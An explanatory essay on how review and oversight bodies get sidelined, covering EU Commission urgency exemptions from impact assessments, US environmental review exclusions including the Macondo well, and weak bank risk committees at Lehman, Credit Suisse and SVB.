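The Commission's Better Regulation guidelines call for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have significant effects and there is a real choice of options. They also call for a public consultation of at least 12 weeks with each assessment. The Commission may skip these steps for good reasons, including "political urgency", which the guidelines do not define. Officials must then publish a shorter analytical document within three months of the proposal. The Commission maintains that the guidelines do not legally bind it.

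Civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman about three uses of this exception. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration in EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) sets out what her staff found in the files.

| | Migrant smuggling | Farm policy | Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|---|
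| Date proposed | 28 November 2023 | 15 March 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
| Main reason for urgency | Operational needs of the EU's police agency | Farmers' protests | Competitiveness |
| Written record of the exemption | None | None | An email giving no reason |
| Analytical document published | About 4½ and 5½ months later (two proposals) | More than nine months later | With the proposal |

In the farm case, the document appeared seven months after the law passed, so it could not have informed the vote. Before proposing the law, the Commission consulted only the four main farming organisations, although the changes concerned environmental rules.

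Omnibus I proposed to simplify EU laws on how companies report on sustainability and check their business for harm to people and the environment (due diligence). The Commission's departments normally get ten working days to comment on a draft law, or at least 48 hours under a fast-track procedure. For Omnibus I, they had less than 24 hours, from a Friday evening to a Saturday evening. The Commission said that it had held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning and that every department it consulted had commented in time. The Ombudsman doubted that they could all have contributed meaningfully.

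There is some evidence that the haste mattered. CEPS's *The European Commission is neglecting evidence-based law-making* (2026) describes what happened when researchers presented their study of Omnibus I to the Parliament. The Commission replied that the three laws involved did not really require duplicate reporting. This contradicted what the researchers considered the strongest justification for the Commission's own proposal. They blame the weekend consultation for one part of the Commission not knowing what another part knew. This is an inference from a single exchange, but internal consultation is meant partly to catch such contradictions.

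The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already raised some of the problems that Omnibus I tried to fix. Bruegel recounts that in 2021 and 2022 the Board criticised the original assessments for neglecting smaller companies and for leaving the two laws with mismatched thresholds. The due diligence proposal went ahead after two negative opinions. In the harm formula, *d* was high and *a* was low, because the Board found serious faults but its findings did not stop the proposal. Three years later the Commission began correcting the laws without a new assessment.

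On 25 November 2025 the Ombudsman found that the shortcomings in the three cases, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act fast, but objected that under its reading of the rules "any situation could in principle be considered 'urgent'" if its political leaders said so. She also noted that the Commission described simplification as a priority, which is different from an emergency. She asked the Commission to define urgency, record who granted each exemption and why, and set minimum standards for proposals that skip an assessment.

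The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons for haste in all three cases. It promised better records and more transparent criteria. It also argued that the Parliament and the national governments considered the evidence sufficient, since they had passed the proposals or were close to doing so. This argument is weak, because legislators can pass a law under political pressure even when the evidence is insufficient.

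On 28 April 2026, the European Commission set out a broader reform in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). Officials are to prepare an impact assessment where feasible, even for urgent proposals with significant effects, and the board is to review it. They may skip these steps only if the timetable is extremely tight. The substitute document must then at least define the problem, explain the chosen approach and assess the main effects, including costs, benefits and consistency with climate goals. To judge urgency, the Commission will consider shocks or crises, the consequences of waiting, legal deadlines, and "political context creating a need for urgent action".

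The last criterion could readmit much of what the others exclude. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026), which closed the cases on 23 June, called it too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. The Ombudsman also noted that the promised records seemed to cover only exemptions that departments request, whereas in her three cases the instruction had come from the top. She welcomed the Commission's commitments overall, but put off judging them until it had revised its guidelines and applied them.

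### How the exception becomes routine

The people who invoke urgency are usually the people who want the proposal. In the farm case, the Commission's political leaders requested a proposal without an assessment, and the Commission later treated their approval of the proposal as approval of the exemption. Leaders know that an assessment will delay a proposal by a year, whereas a fault missed by skipping it may surface only years later, perhaps under somebody else. Even a conscientious leader will therefore tend to find more cases urgent than an outsider would.

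Poor records make the next exemption easier to justify, because without a recorded reason it is harder to argue that the last case was more urgent. The Commission normally logs exemptions in its planning system, but in two of the three cases it said it had no entry because urgency had left no time for planning. Under the guidelines, a proposal without an impact assessment does not need a public consultation either.

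Once a law passes, its success seems to confirm the judgement that it was urgent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the speed with which legislators passed the farm law confirmed its urgency. A skipped assessment also produces no findings that could show it was a mistake to skip it. This resembles normalisation of deviance, except that the departure has official permission.

Having an outsider judge urgency could interrupt this process, but the April reform leaves decisions on exemptions to the commissioner responsible for better regulation. The complainants noted that this commissioner is also in charge of simplification, and that the rules name nobody else to decide on the commissioner's own proposals. The Commission presented ten omnibus packages in 2025, all without an impact assessment. Regelrådet's *RegWatchEurope scrutiny of the omnibus for simplification process* (2026) reports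 on a study in which a network of national scrutiny bodies examined the first six. Those six covered more than 50 existing EU laws, and only one of the seven countries studied had made even a preliminary assessment of its own.

### How many proposals skip the assessment

In 2025, 38 (33%) of the European Commission's 116 proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's main route for making laws, came with an impact assessment. Ten of those 38 shared a single assessment, so the count overstates the amount of analysis. The Council of the European Union's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) puts the average since 2014 at 47%, with a high of 67% in 2017 and a low of 15% in 2024.

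Many minor or technical proposals need no assessment, so these shares do not measure rule-breaking. The 48 proposals from the Commission's published work programmes are a better test, because as a general rule they should have an assessment. Only 23 had one, another 23 had the shorter substitute document, and two had neither.

Of the 116 proposals, 78 lacked an assessment, and 43 of these had a substitute. The Commission attributes the high number of substitutes to its omnibus and simplification proposals, which it considers politically urgent. For the 35 with neither, its reasons included a narrow or technical scope (eight cases) and urgency (eight). It gave no reason in two cases.

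The figures rise and fall rather than decline steadily. The Council's report links the swings to the EU's political cycle, and 2024 was an election year with few new proposals. According to Bruegel, the share was only 5% during the pandemic in 2019–2020 and later recovered. The use of the exception for a planned, continuing programme seems new. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, opposes much of the simplification agenda, but its *Reply to the call for evidence on Better Regulation* (2026) cites a count by the Parliament's researchers. They found that 62 of the current Commission's first 80 proposals after it took office in December 2024 had no assessment.

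As coverage fell, the assessments that officials did write improved. Anglmayer and colleagues rated them 3.3 out of 5 on average in 2020 and 2021, 3.8 in 2023 and 3.5 in 2024, when there were only six assessments. An organisation that tracked only this score would have missed the growing number of proposals that had no assessment.

The legislators also skip assessments. The European Parliament has expressed regret that the Commission is carrying out fewer of them. Yet both the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed to assess their own substantial amendments where appropriate. According to the Commission, the Parliament used to do so occasionally but has stopped, and the Council has never done it.

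### The case for speed and proportion

Some of the Commission's deadlines were real. Without a change in the law, many more large companies would have had to report on sustainability for the 2025 financial year, and an assessment begun in February 2025 would probably have arrived too late to help them. But that deadline is a better argument for quickly postponing the duty, which needs little analysis, than for quickly rewriting it. The Commission answers that separating the postponement from the rewrite would have lengthened the process and left companies more uncertain.

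Its argument about proportion is stronger. Assessments can run to hundreds of pages, and officials must cover a growing list of subjects, from small businesses to digital policy. Bruegel, which criticises the omnibus shortcuts, also wants fewer requirements and suspects that the added subjects have harmed the core analysis. Under the April reform, officials will identify a proposal's main effects at the start and study those in depth. The Commission expects this to free time to assess more proposals.

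If that happens, the reform will be a justified revision, since complaints about overloaded assessments predate the omnibus packages. The risk comes from a new category of "targeted initiatives", which adjust existing laws without significantly changing their aims. The board will recommend improvements for these instead of giving an opinion that can block the proposal. They will get more scrutiny than proposals with no assessment get today, but less than full assessments get. The Commission will presumably decide which proposals qualify. Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, written for a network of free-market think tanks, fears that the emphasis on speed will weaken analysis that is already patchy. About 39% of the assessments for directives from 2022 to 2024 did not measure financial or administrative costs.

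### What scrutiny bodies achieve

Scrutiny bodies often send back the assessments that do reach them. Bruegel reports that the EU's board gives a negative opinion on about 40% of submissions. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covers 122 assessments since 2023. The committee rated 70% of them fit for purpose on first submission and 95% after its scrutiny. Half of the Home Office's first submissions failed, compared with one in seven from the Department for Transport.

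These figures show that scrutiny improves documents, or at least brings them closer to what the reviewers want, but not how often it led a minister to choose a different policy. The British rating also excludes plans for monitoring a law once it is in force, so a proposal can pass even if the committee considers its monitoring plan very weak.

Anglmayer and colleagues found that EU assessments which fully took up the board's comments averaged 3.7, against 3.3 for those that took them up partly. The comments may have helped, or better-run departments may both write better assessments and respond more fully to criticism. Having a scrutiny body also doesn't guarantee stable quality. Regelrådet's *Annual report 2025 submitted to the ministry of Climate and Enterprise* (2026) shows that Sweden's council found 41% of assessments acceptable in 2025, down from around 60% over the previous several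 years. A fall in a single year could reflect worse work, stricter marking or a different mix of proposals.

A negative opinion can also lead to revision without stopping a proposal for long. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment accompanying the proposal for an Industrial Decarbonisation Accelerator Act* records a negative opinion on a plan to support cleaner industry. After officials resubmitted the report in October 2025, the board let the plan proceed on condition that they revise the report again before consulting other departments.

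Bruegel's best examples of assessments that informed policy come from climate and farming, where the Commission had built up data and models over many years. To test different reforms for the farm policy of the 2020s, officials combined seven models, one of which drew on the accounts of 86,000 farms. Such preparation makes a quick assessment more feasible in an emergency, but the Commission still amended the same policy in 2024 without one. Some national delegations have since asked whether the board could give an opinion when the Commission claims that a proposal's effects are too small to need an assessment. The Commission currently makes that judgement alone.

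## Longer documents and wider exemptions: environmental reviews

Federal agencies in the United States also decide for themselves whether a project's effects are too small to need a full study, but opponents can challenge that decision in court. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they build, fund or approve before they commit to it. The threat of a lawsuit gives an agency a reason to leave nothing out of its study, or to look for an exemption from writing one.

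### Three levels of review

The lightest level is the *categorical exclusion*, an exemption for a type of action that normally has no significant effect on the environment. Agencies list their exclusions in advance and invite public comment on them. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies created most exclusions by examining their existing activities and picking out those that had consistently done no significant harm. Before using an exclusion, an official must check that the project fits the category and that no "extraordinary circumstances" make it riskier than usual.

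If no exclusion fits and it is unclear whether the effects will be significant, the agency writes an *environmental assessment*. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or to a full *environmental impact statement*. The agency publishes a draft of the statement comparing the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. It then takes comments, publishes a final version and records its decision.

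| Level | Estimated share of reviews | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | About 95% | No government-wide figures |
| Environmental assessment | Under 5% | 9.6 months on average at the Department of Transportation (2021–2023) |
| Environmental impact statement | Under 1% | Median of 2.2 years (2024) |

The times come from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act. The council also estimated the shares, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported in 2014. These estimates are rough because agencies do not routinely count their exclusions and assessments.

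Agencies have been finishing full statements faster. The median time was 3.6 years for those finished in 2019, and 41% of those finished in 2024 took two years or less. The statements are still long, though. The council's count for 2013 to 2018 found an average of 661 pages and a median of 447, excluding appendices. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre in Utah, puts the average at over 1,000 pages and says statements have grown longer over time.

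### What a court can order

In 1978 a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service's impact statement had almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices. The state's game department warned that the local herd of mule deer could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service estimated about 15%. The statement listed ways to protect the deer, such as zoning to limit building on their winter range. But most of these were up to state and local governments, and nobody had yet worked out the details. The Forest Service decided to issue a permit anyway.

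An appeals court ruled that the agency had to develop the protective measures first, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must take a "hard look" at the consequences and publish its findings, but it may then decide that other values matter more. The Forest Service could lawfully have issued the permit even if it expected the entire herd to be lost. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, can forbid particular harms, but the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

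A judge can therefore send back a statement with a missing chapter, but cannot order the safer choice. Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost a project $20 million in delays, and an extra chapter costs $100,000 to write. If the chapter lowers the chance of losing by one percentage point, it saves $200,000 on average, so it is worth writing even if it could not change anyone's mind about the project.

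In *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*, the renewable energy trade group ACORE blames longer reviews on agencies' need to "litigation-proof" them. The time needed for an environmental impact statement rose by more than a month each year from 2000 to 2012, according to figures from an association of environmental professionals. The figures appear in a news story reproduced in the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Costs, benefits of NEPA reviews tough to pin down*.

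That trend fits the lawsuit explanation but doesn't prove it, since projects may also have become more complicated or more controversial. We can largely only guess how much of a long statement the deciding official reads. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the Act, finds that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay over a project's whole life.

### How exemptions widen

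In 2003 the Forest Service had one exclusion for managing vegetation, covering work to improve timber stands or wildlife habitat. It soon added four more. GAO found that the service approved 3,018 vegetation projects from 2003 to 2005, about 72% of them under exclusions. The excluded projects covered less than half of the 6.3 million acres treated and were, on average, about a third the size of the others. The figures would look much the same whether the service was sensibly separating small projects from large ones or staff were cutting large projects into pieces.

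Exclusions have a legitimate purpose. A witness told the House Natural Resources Committee in 2007 that they were an important part of using the Act wisely, because not every federal decision needs the same treatment. The Clean Air Task Force (2026), an environmental group, found that energy-related federal actions overwhelmingly relied on exclusions. It used a collection of 120,000 review documents, of which nearly 21,000 involved low-carbon technologies and nearly 11,000 involved fossil fuels.

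Without a regular count, it is hard to tell whether exclusions cover a growing share of federal actions, even where the list of exclusions has clearly grown. If the activity an exclusion describes becomes more dangerous, the exclusion also covers more risk, even with no change in its wording.

### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 crew members. The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency then in charge of offshore drilling, had approved BP's exploration plan and drilling permits under categorical exclusions dating from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling became widespread. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) traces the decisions that led to the well.

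The agency had studied oil spills, but in earlier, broader documents. Under a practice called *tiering*, officials study general questions once and refer to the answers when they review each site.

| Date | Document | Treatment of spills |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Assessment of deepwater drilling | Controlling a blowout could take 60–120 days; more research needed |
| April 2007 | Two impact statements for oil leasing | Oil from deepwater spills would degrade before reaching shore, with "minimal" impact |
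| October 2007 | Assessment of the lease sale | No new significant impacts |
| March and April 2009 | Exclusion reviews of BP's exploration plan | No spill analysis, because earlier documents had covered the subject |

The officials who approved the 2000 assessment decided none of the suggested research was important enough to delay drilling. The "minimal" forecast relied partly on the record of spills in American waters since 1964. That record excluded Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months after a blowout in 1979. The agency knew about Ixtoc but did not consider a spill on that scale reasonably foreseeable.

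The 2007 statements discussed two classes of spills, over 1,000 and over 10,000 barrels. BP's exploration plan put the worst case at 162,000 barrels a day. Another office in the same agency compared that figure with BP's cleanup capacity, but the figure never appeared in the agency's environmental documents. In the harm formula, *d* was low because the most important evidence was in a different file.

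The exclusion had exceptions for "relatively untested deepwater" and for new or unusual technology. Macondo lay under almost 5,000 feet of water. Companies had drilled 3,754 deepwater wells by 2010, compared with at least 330 by 1986. The agency could have cited that record to argue that deep water was no longer untested, though drilling many wells provides little evidence about how to stop one that is out of control. BP submitted its last permit application on 15 April 2010, and the agency approved it the same day. After the explosion five days later, oil flowed for 87 days, within the range given in the 2000 assessment.

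Time limits, as well as carelessness, led the agency to use exclusions. The law gave it at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and even a short assessment usually takes months. Interior Secretary Salazar cited this limit and the earlier impact statements in a Senate hearing quoted in emptywheel's *Sheldon Whitehouse Lists the NEPA Exclusions* (2010). The industry also wanted more exemptions. *US Exempted BP's Gulf Drilling From Environmental Impact Study*, a press report carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes BP lobbying, 11 days before the explosion, to expand them.

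A separate assessment of the well would probably not have prevented the blowout. Environmental reviewers would very likely not have inspected the well's cement, and they might have copied the "minimal" forecast from the earlier statements. But they would have had a better chance of noticing that BP's worst-case spill was far larger than the spills in those statements, and of asking how anyone would contain it. Legal Planet's *New NEPA Procedures for Offshore Drilling* (2010) calls the earlier spill analysis cursory and over-optimistic. The council did not judge whether that analysis was adequate.

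The council recommended reviewing the exclusions and analysing unlikely but catastrophic spills, and the reorganised agency agreed to use these recommendations as a guide. In August 2010 the Interior Department restricted exclusions for deepwater drilling while it reviewed them. The administration also asked Congress to extend the 30-day limit. The review could have weakened even if staff worked as hard as before, because the industry had moved into deeper water while the exclusions stayed the same.

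### What happens after approval

The Act deals mainly with what an agency does before it approves a project, so officials have little reason to check their forecasts afterwards. Researchers have occasionally done so. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (Culhane, Friesema and Beecher, 1987) compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what happened. Few were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were close, and many were too vague to be proved wrong. An audit of Australian statements by Buckley (1991) found that specific, testable predictions were 44% accurate on average, and less accurate where the harm was worse than expected. Both studies are old and could test only effects that somebody had measured.

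Promised mitigation, meaning steps to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm, matters even more, because an agency that expects significant harm can avoid writing a full statement by committing to measures that would make the harm insignificant. If nobody carries out those measures, the agency has skipped the full study because of a promise that was not kept.

In the Macondo documents, the Council on Environmental Quality found that officials relied on mitigation in the broad early reviews but did not consistently mention it in later reviews of particular leases and sites. The 2000 assessment proposed evaluating certain measures to prevent and contain spills, but those measures did not appear in the 2007 statements, the lease conditions or the exclusion reviews. The council noted that the agency does enforce earlier commitments, so a measure missing from the later documents may still have been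 applied.

The problem extended well beyond offshore drilling. In a 1997 study of the Act's first 25 years, the council found that agencies seldom collected long-term data on the actual effects of their projects or on whether mitigation worked. In 2014 GAO still found little information on the costs and benefits of reviews.

### How review changed agencies from within

The best evidence that the Act changed decisions comes from *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), political scientist Serge Taylor's study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other waterworks. To write impact statements, both agencies had to employ environmental specialists such as biologists. These specialists worked alongside the engineers and foresters while a project was still being designed, and could get a damaging feature removed before the agency published a draft.

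Their influence depended partly on outsiders. A biologist who objected to a dam could warn colleagues that an environmental group would find the same fault and sue. The group needed the published analysis to know what to object to. In Taylor's account, a review that cannot block a project can still affect decisions if its writers have outside allies who can challenge the project.

Such changes come before any verdict, so counting the share of decisions changed misses most of them. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court likewise described the Act's procedures as "almost certain" to affect decisions, but it gave no data. Taylor's evidence comes from the Act's early years, when agencies were hiring their first environmental staff and the lawsuits were new. That evidence shows that the review once worked in at least some offices, so later decay is possible but not proven.

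### Page limits, deference and missing regulations

In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to 150 pages and gave agencies two years to finish them. Statements for unusually complex projects may run to 300 pages. Appendices do not count, so an agency can meet the limit by moving material into them. An agency can also extend the deadline, though the council's 2024 rules allowed this only in writing and only for as long as the agency needed to finish (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

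The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) changed the risk agencies face from lawsuits. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A federal board had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out the approval because the board had not fully analysed the additional oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

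The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Courts must now give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, that the project under review might encourage. A flawed statement does not necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after a fuller study.

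All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but three did not join the majority's reasoning. As the law firm Fredrikson notes, Justice Sotomayor wrote that the result followed from existing precedent, while the majority called its ruling a "course correction". Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones.

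The council's regulations had set common procedures for all agencies since 1978, but the council withdrew them after an executive order in January 2025. Congress's page and time limits still apply, but each agency now follows its own procedures. Several agencies, including the Interior Department, have moved many of these procedures from regulations into handbooks, which are easier to change. In April 2025, the Interior Department cited a national energy emergency and introduced 14-day assessments and roughly 28-day impact statements for some energy projects. Like the European Commission's urgency exception, this lets the officials who want a project decide how quickly to review it.

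As of 2026, agencies still made little use of tiering, which could shorten reviews without dropping subjects from them. The Clean Air Task Force found that only 161 of 1,326 assessments and statements for low-carbon projects, about 12%, were tiered or were the broad reviews on which tiering depends. Tiered statements took less time than ordinary ones, but the comparison omits the time spent on the earlier, broader review. Tiering also failed at Macondo, so it saves time safely only if officials carry the important facts into the later review and check whether they are still true.

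### Less waste or less scrutiny

The majority in *Seven County* saw the changes as removing waste. It argued that intrusive courts had led agencies "to prepare ever longer EISs", and that opponents used the Act to delay even wind and solar farms. If much of a statement exists to satisfy a judge, an agency can cut that material without losing anything that would have informed the decision. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, Schiff and Yates go as far as to say that the ruling ended the modern era of environmental law where the Act is concerned.

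Critics think the ruling reduces scrutiny. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, objects that the Court suddenly presented sweeping deference as a "bedrock principle". *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* includes the ruling among six cases that it describes as an accelerating decline of American environmental law. If Taylor was right about how the Act worked, the critics have a strong argument, because a biologist inside an agency has less influence once colleagues know that a court will probably excuse an omission from the review.

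The case for removing waste is strongest for length. A 3,600-page statement is unlikely to help anyone make a decision, and a page limit could make important facts easier to find. The case is weaker for delay, because the median time to finish a statement had already fallen from 3.6 years to 2.2 before the ruling. The Council on Environmental Quality also cautions that agencies began many of the recently finished statements before the reforms, so the reforms' full effect will take several more years to appear.

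Neither the page limit nor judicial deference requires anyone to check whether a review's predictions came true. Agencies have rarely collected the data on actual harm that would show whether shorter reviews are justified. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) expects the ruling to shift the risk of litigation rather than eliminate it, and expects state and local laws to play a larger part in what gets built.

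## Reviewers without power: corporate risk committees

In Taylor's account of the Forest Service, biologists had influence partly because an outside group might sue over what they found. People who review risks inside a private company rarely have that kind of outside support. They usually answer to executives who want the deal or the product, so the company decides how much weight their objections carry.

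Banks provide the best-documented cases because lawyers and regulators can read their internal records after a large loss. A bank's *risk committee* is a group of directors or senior managers who oversee the risks the bank takes. It usually works with a *chief risk officer*, the executive whose staff measure those risks and set limits on them.

### What a risk committee needs

A risk committee needs information that doesn't come only from the people making the trades, and members with enough expertise to notice when a reassuring number comes from a bad model. It needs enough meeting time, and it needs to meet often, because a trading position can double between two quarterly meetings. It also needs access to the board, which otherwise might never hear that executives rejected the committee's advice. Finally, it needs authority to stop a transaction, or at least to delay it until the board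 decides.

A risk committee's lack of authority can go unnoticed for years. As long as executives happen to agree with the committee, it makes no difference whether it can veto decisions or only advise.

### Lehman Brothers: four meetings in two years

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, had a finance and risk committee on its board. According to Lehman's proxy statements to shareholders, this committee met twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. In those years the bank was investing heavily in commercial property and lending for corporate takeovers. A committee that meets every six months can approve a general policy, but it will hear about most purchases after the bank has made them.

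Lehman's full board also discussed risk, so the directors heard about it outside those four meetings too. But some of the figures they saw were incomplete. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, found that Lehman had left its property and private equity investments out of its stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a market crash. Extra meetings spent studying those figures would have helped little.

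### Credit Suisse: warnings without deadlines

In March 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client, Archegos Capital Management, defaulted. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. The Swiss bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Credit Suisse's resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) concluded that the bank's systems had worked well enough to reveal the danger, but that staff had failed to act on it.

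Archegos made many of its bets through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares without owning them. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019 Archegos asked for easier terms, and the bank cut its standard margin on swaps from 15–25% to 7.5%. The dollar amount of the deposit stayed the same for the life of a swap, so it covered a smaller fraction of the position as share prices rose. A $7.5 million deposit on a $100 million position, for example, would cover only 3.75% of it once the position doubled in value. The bank could demand more margin when Archegos bet too much on one stock, but it never used that right.

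Two groups monitored Archegos. One was a risk team inside the business unit that served it, and the other was an independent credit risk department that set limits on how much the bank could lose.

| Date | What staff knew | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure was over ten times its $20 million limit | Accepted the business unit's assurance that margins were adequate |
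| July 2020 | Estimated loss in a crash was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million | Discussed higher margins, then let the discussions lapse |
| September 2020 | Estimated loss was almost twice the limit even under a milder test | Asked for news of any changes, with no deadline |
| January–February 2021 | Archegos's credit rating had fallen | Raised both limits |
| 8 March 2021 | Archegos's swap positions were worth $20 billion, four times the next-largest client's | Planned to move it to stricter margin terms within weeks |
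| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos was ignoring the proposed terms | Paid it $2.4 billion in excess margin |

Some important information never reached the independent department. The head of the business unit's risk team had previously handled Archegos in a sales role. In February 2021, software engineers told him that the bank's existing margin rules, if applied to the swaps, would require another $3 billion from Archegos. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure on. He asked for more lenient rules instead, and the resulting proposal called for about $1.3 billion.

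Months earlier, an analyst in the independent department had warned his supervisor that the business unit's risk team was short of reliable staff and that "a salesperson learning the role" was running it. The supervisor agreed, and they raised the matter with the team, which assured them it was making progress.

The decisions in the September and 8 March rows came from a new committee, which Credit Suisse had created after losing $214 million on another fund, Malachite. It was meant to find clients whose risks were large compared with the revenue they brought in. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer led it, and it was supposed to meet monthly. It discussed Archegos at its first meeting, then not again for nearly six months. Unlike Lehman's committee, it had a suitable schedule and the power to direct remedies, but it didn't follow the schedule or use that power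 in time. The investment bank's chief executive and the whole group's chief risk officer could not recall hearing about Archegos before 24 March, two days before the default.

The bank's staff had reasons to hesitate. When the credit risk department suggested demanding another $1 billion in margin, the business unit replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Losing a client would hurt the unit immediately, whereas the crash might never come. Both groups also doubted one of the warning measures, potential exposure, for all clients after the bank changed how it was calculated in January 2020. When the stress test showed a breach too, the business unit argued for replacing its "Severe Equity Crash" scenario with one called "Bad Week", and the credit risk department agreed.

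An earlier review of Archegos was a formality from the start. Hwang's previous fund had pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012. In 2015 and 2018, the bank reviewed the risk that Archegos posed to its reputation. The investigators call the first review "largely perfunctory". The second used some of the same documents, and neither led to any conditions on the relationship.

After the loss, Credit Suisse removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported. Four directors of the bank and its subsidiaries oversaw the investigation, which may have made it more lenient towards the board than an outside inquiry would have been. But the account of what the risk staff knew is based on more than 80 interviews and the bank's own records, and the bank seems to have had little reason to invent evidence so damaging to itself.

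### Silicon Valley Bank: a vacancy and a weak post

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) concluded that SVB's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about those they identified.

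SVB had no working chief risk officer for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta stopped performing the role in April and left in October, and Kim Olson took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023), though Fortune (2023) dates Olson's appointment to January 2023. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Clifford Rossi, a former risk chief at a Citigroup lending unit, said such gaps were not unheard of. His own post had been empty for eight months before he joined in 2007, and Citigroup fared badly in the crisis that followed. Rossi also thought the directors on SVB's risk committee appeared to lack risk management expertise.

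SVB bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a chief risk officer, so the vacancy does not explain those purchases. On paper, that officer had a strong position. Fortune reports that she answered directly to the risk committee, which had seven members by 2023 and was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the chief risk officer.

In practice the risk officer's post was weaker. Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes findings in supervisory documents that the risk function either lacked authority or had not used it effectively. The committee also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the risk officer's performance, which gave the officer a reason to avoid quarrelling with the chief executive. Senior managers' pay was not tied to the bank's risk management goals, so they lost little by ignoring the officer.

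SVB also resembled Credit Suisse in how it handled an unwelcome measurement. According to the Fed's full review, the bank changed its assumptions in April 2022 about how long customers would keep their deposits. This reduced its measured interest-rate risk without changing the bonds it held.

Regulators knew of problems in SVB's leadership. On 31 May 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and CDFPI (2022), California's financial regulator, wrote to SVB's board after jointly assessing the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management. According to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, supervisors then spent more than seven months drafting an enforcement action, and SVB failed before they delivered it. The Fed's account may still change, because the Federal Reserve Board has since begun its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*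 and describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope.

### Do stronger risk functions prevent losses?

Three failures can show how risk committees go wrong, but not whether better ones prevent losses, because some banks with weak committees survive. Two statistical studies compare larger numbers of banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive and earned nearly as much as the chief executive, and if its risk committee had experienced members and met often. Banks with high scores before the 2007–2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it and lower *tail risk*, which the study measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. The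 link with tail risk also held from 1995 to 2010.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, found that banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. Independent directors may have pressed for the risks that shareholders wanted at the time.

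Careful banks may choose stronger committees. In an invented example, 50 careful banks each lose 10% in a crisis and 50 reckless banks each lose 30%. Committees have no effect, but 40 of the careful banks have strong ones and only 10 of the reckless banks do. The banks with strong committees lose 14% on average, and the others lose 26%. A researcher who could not observe carefulness would credit the committees with reducing losses by 12 percentage points.

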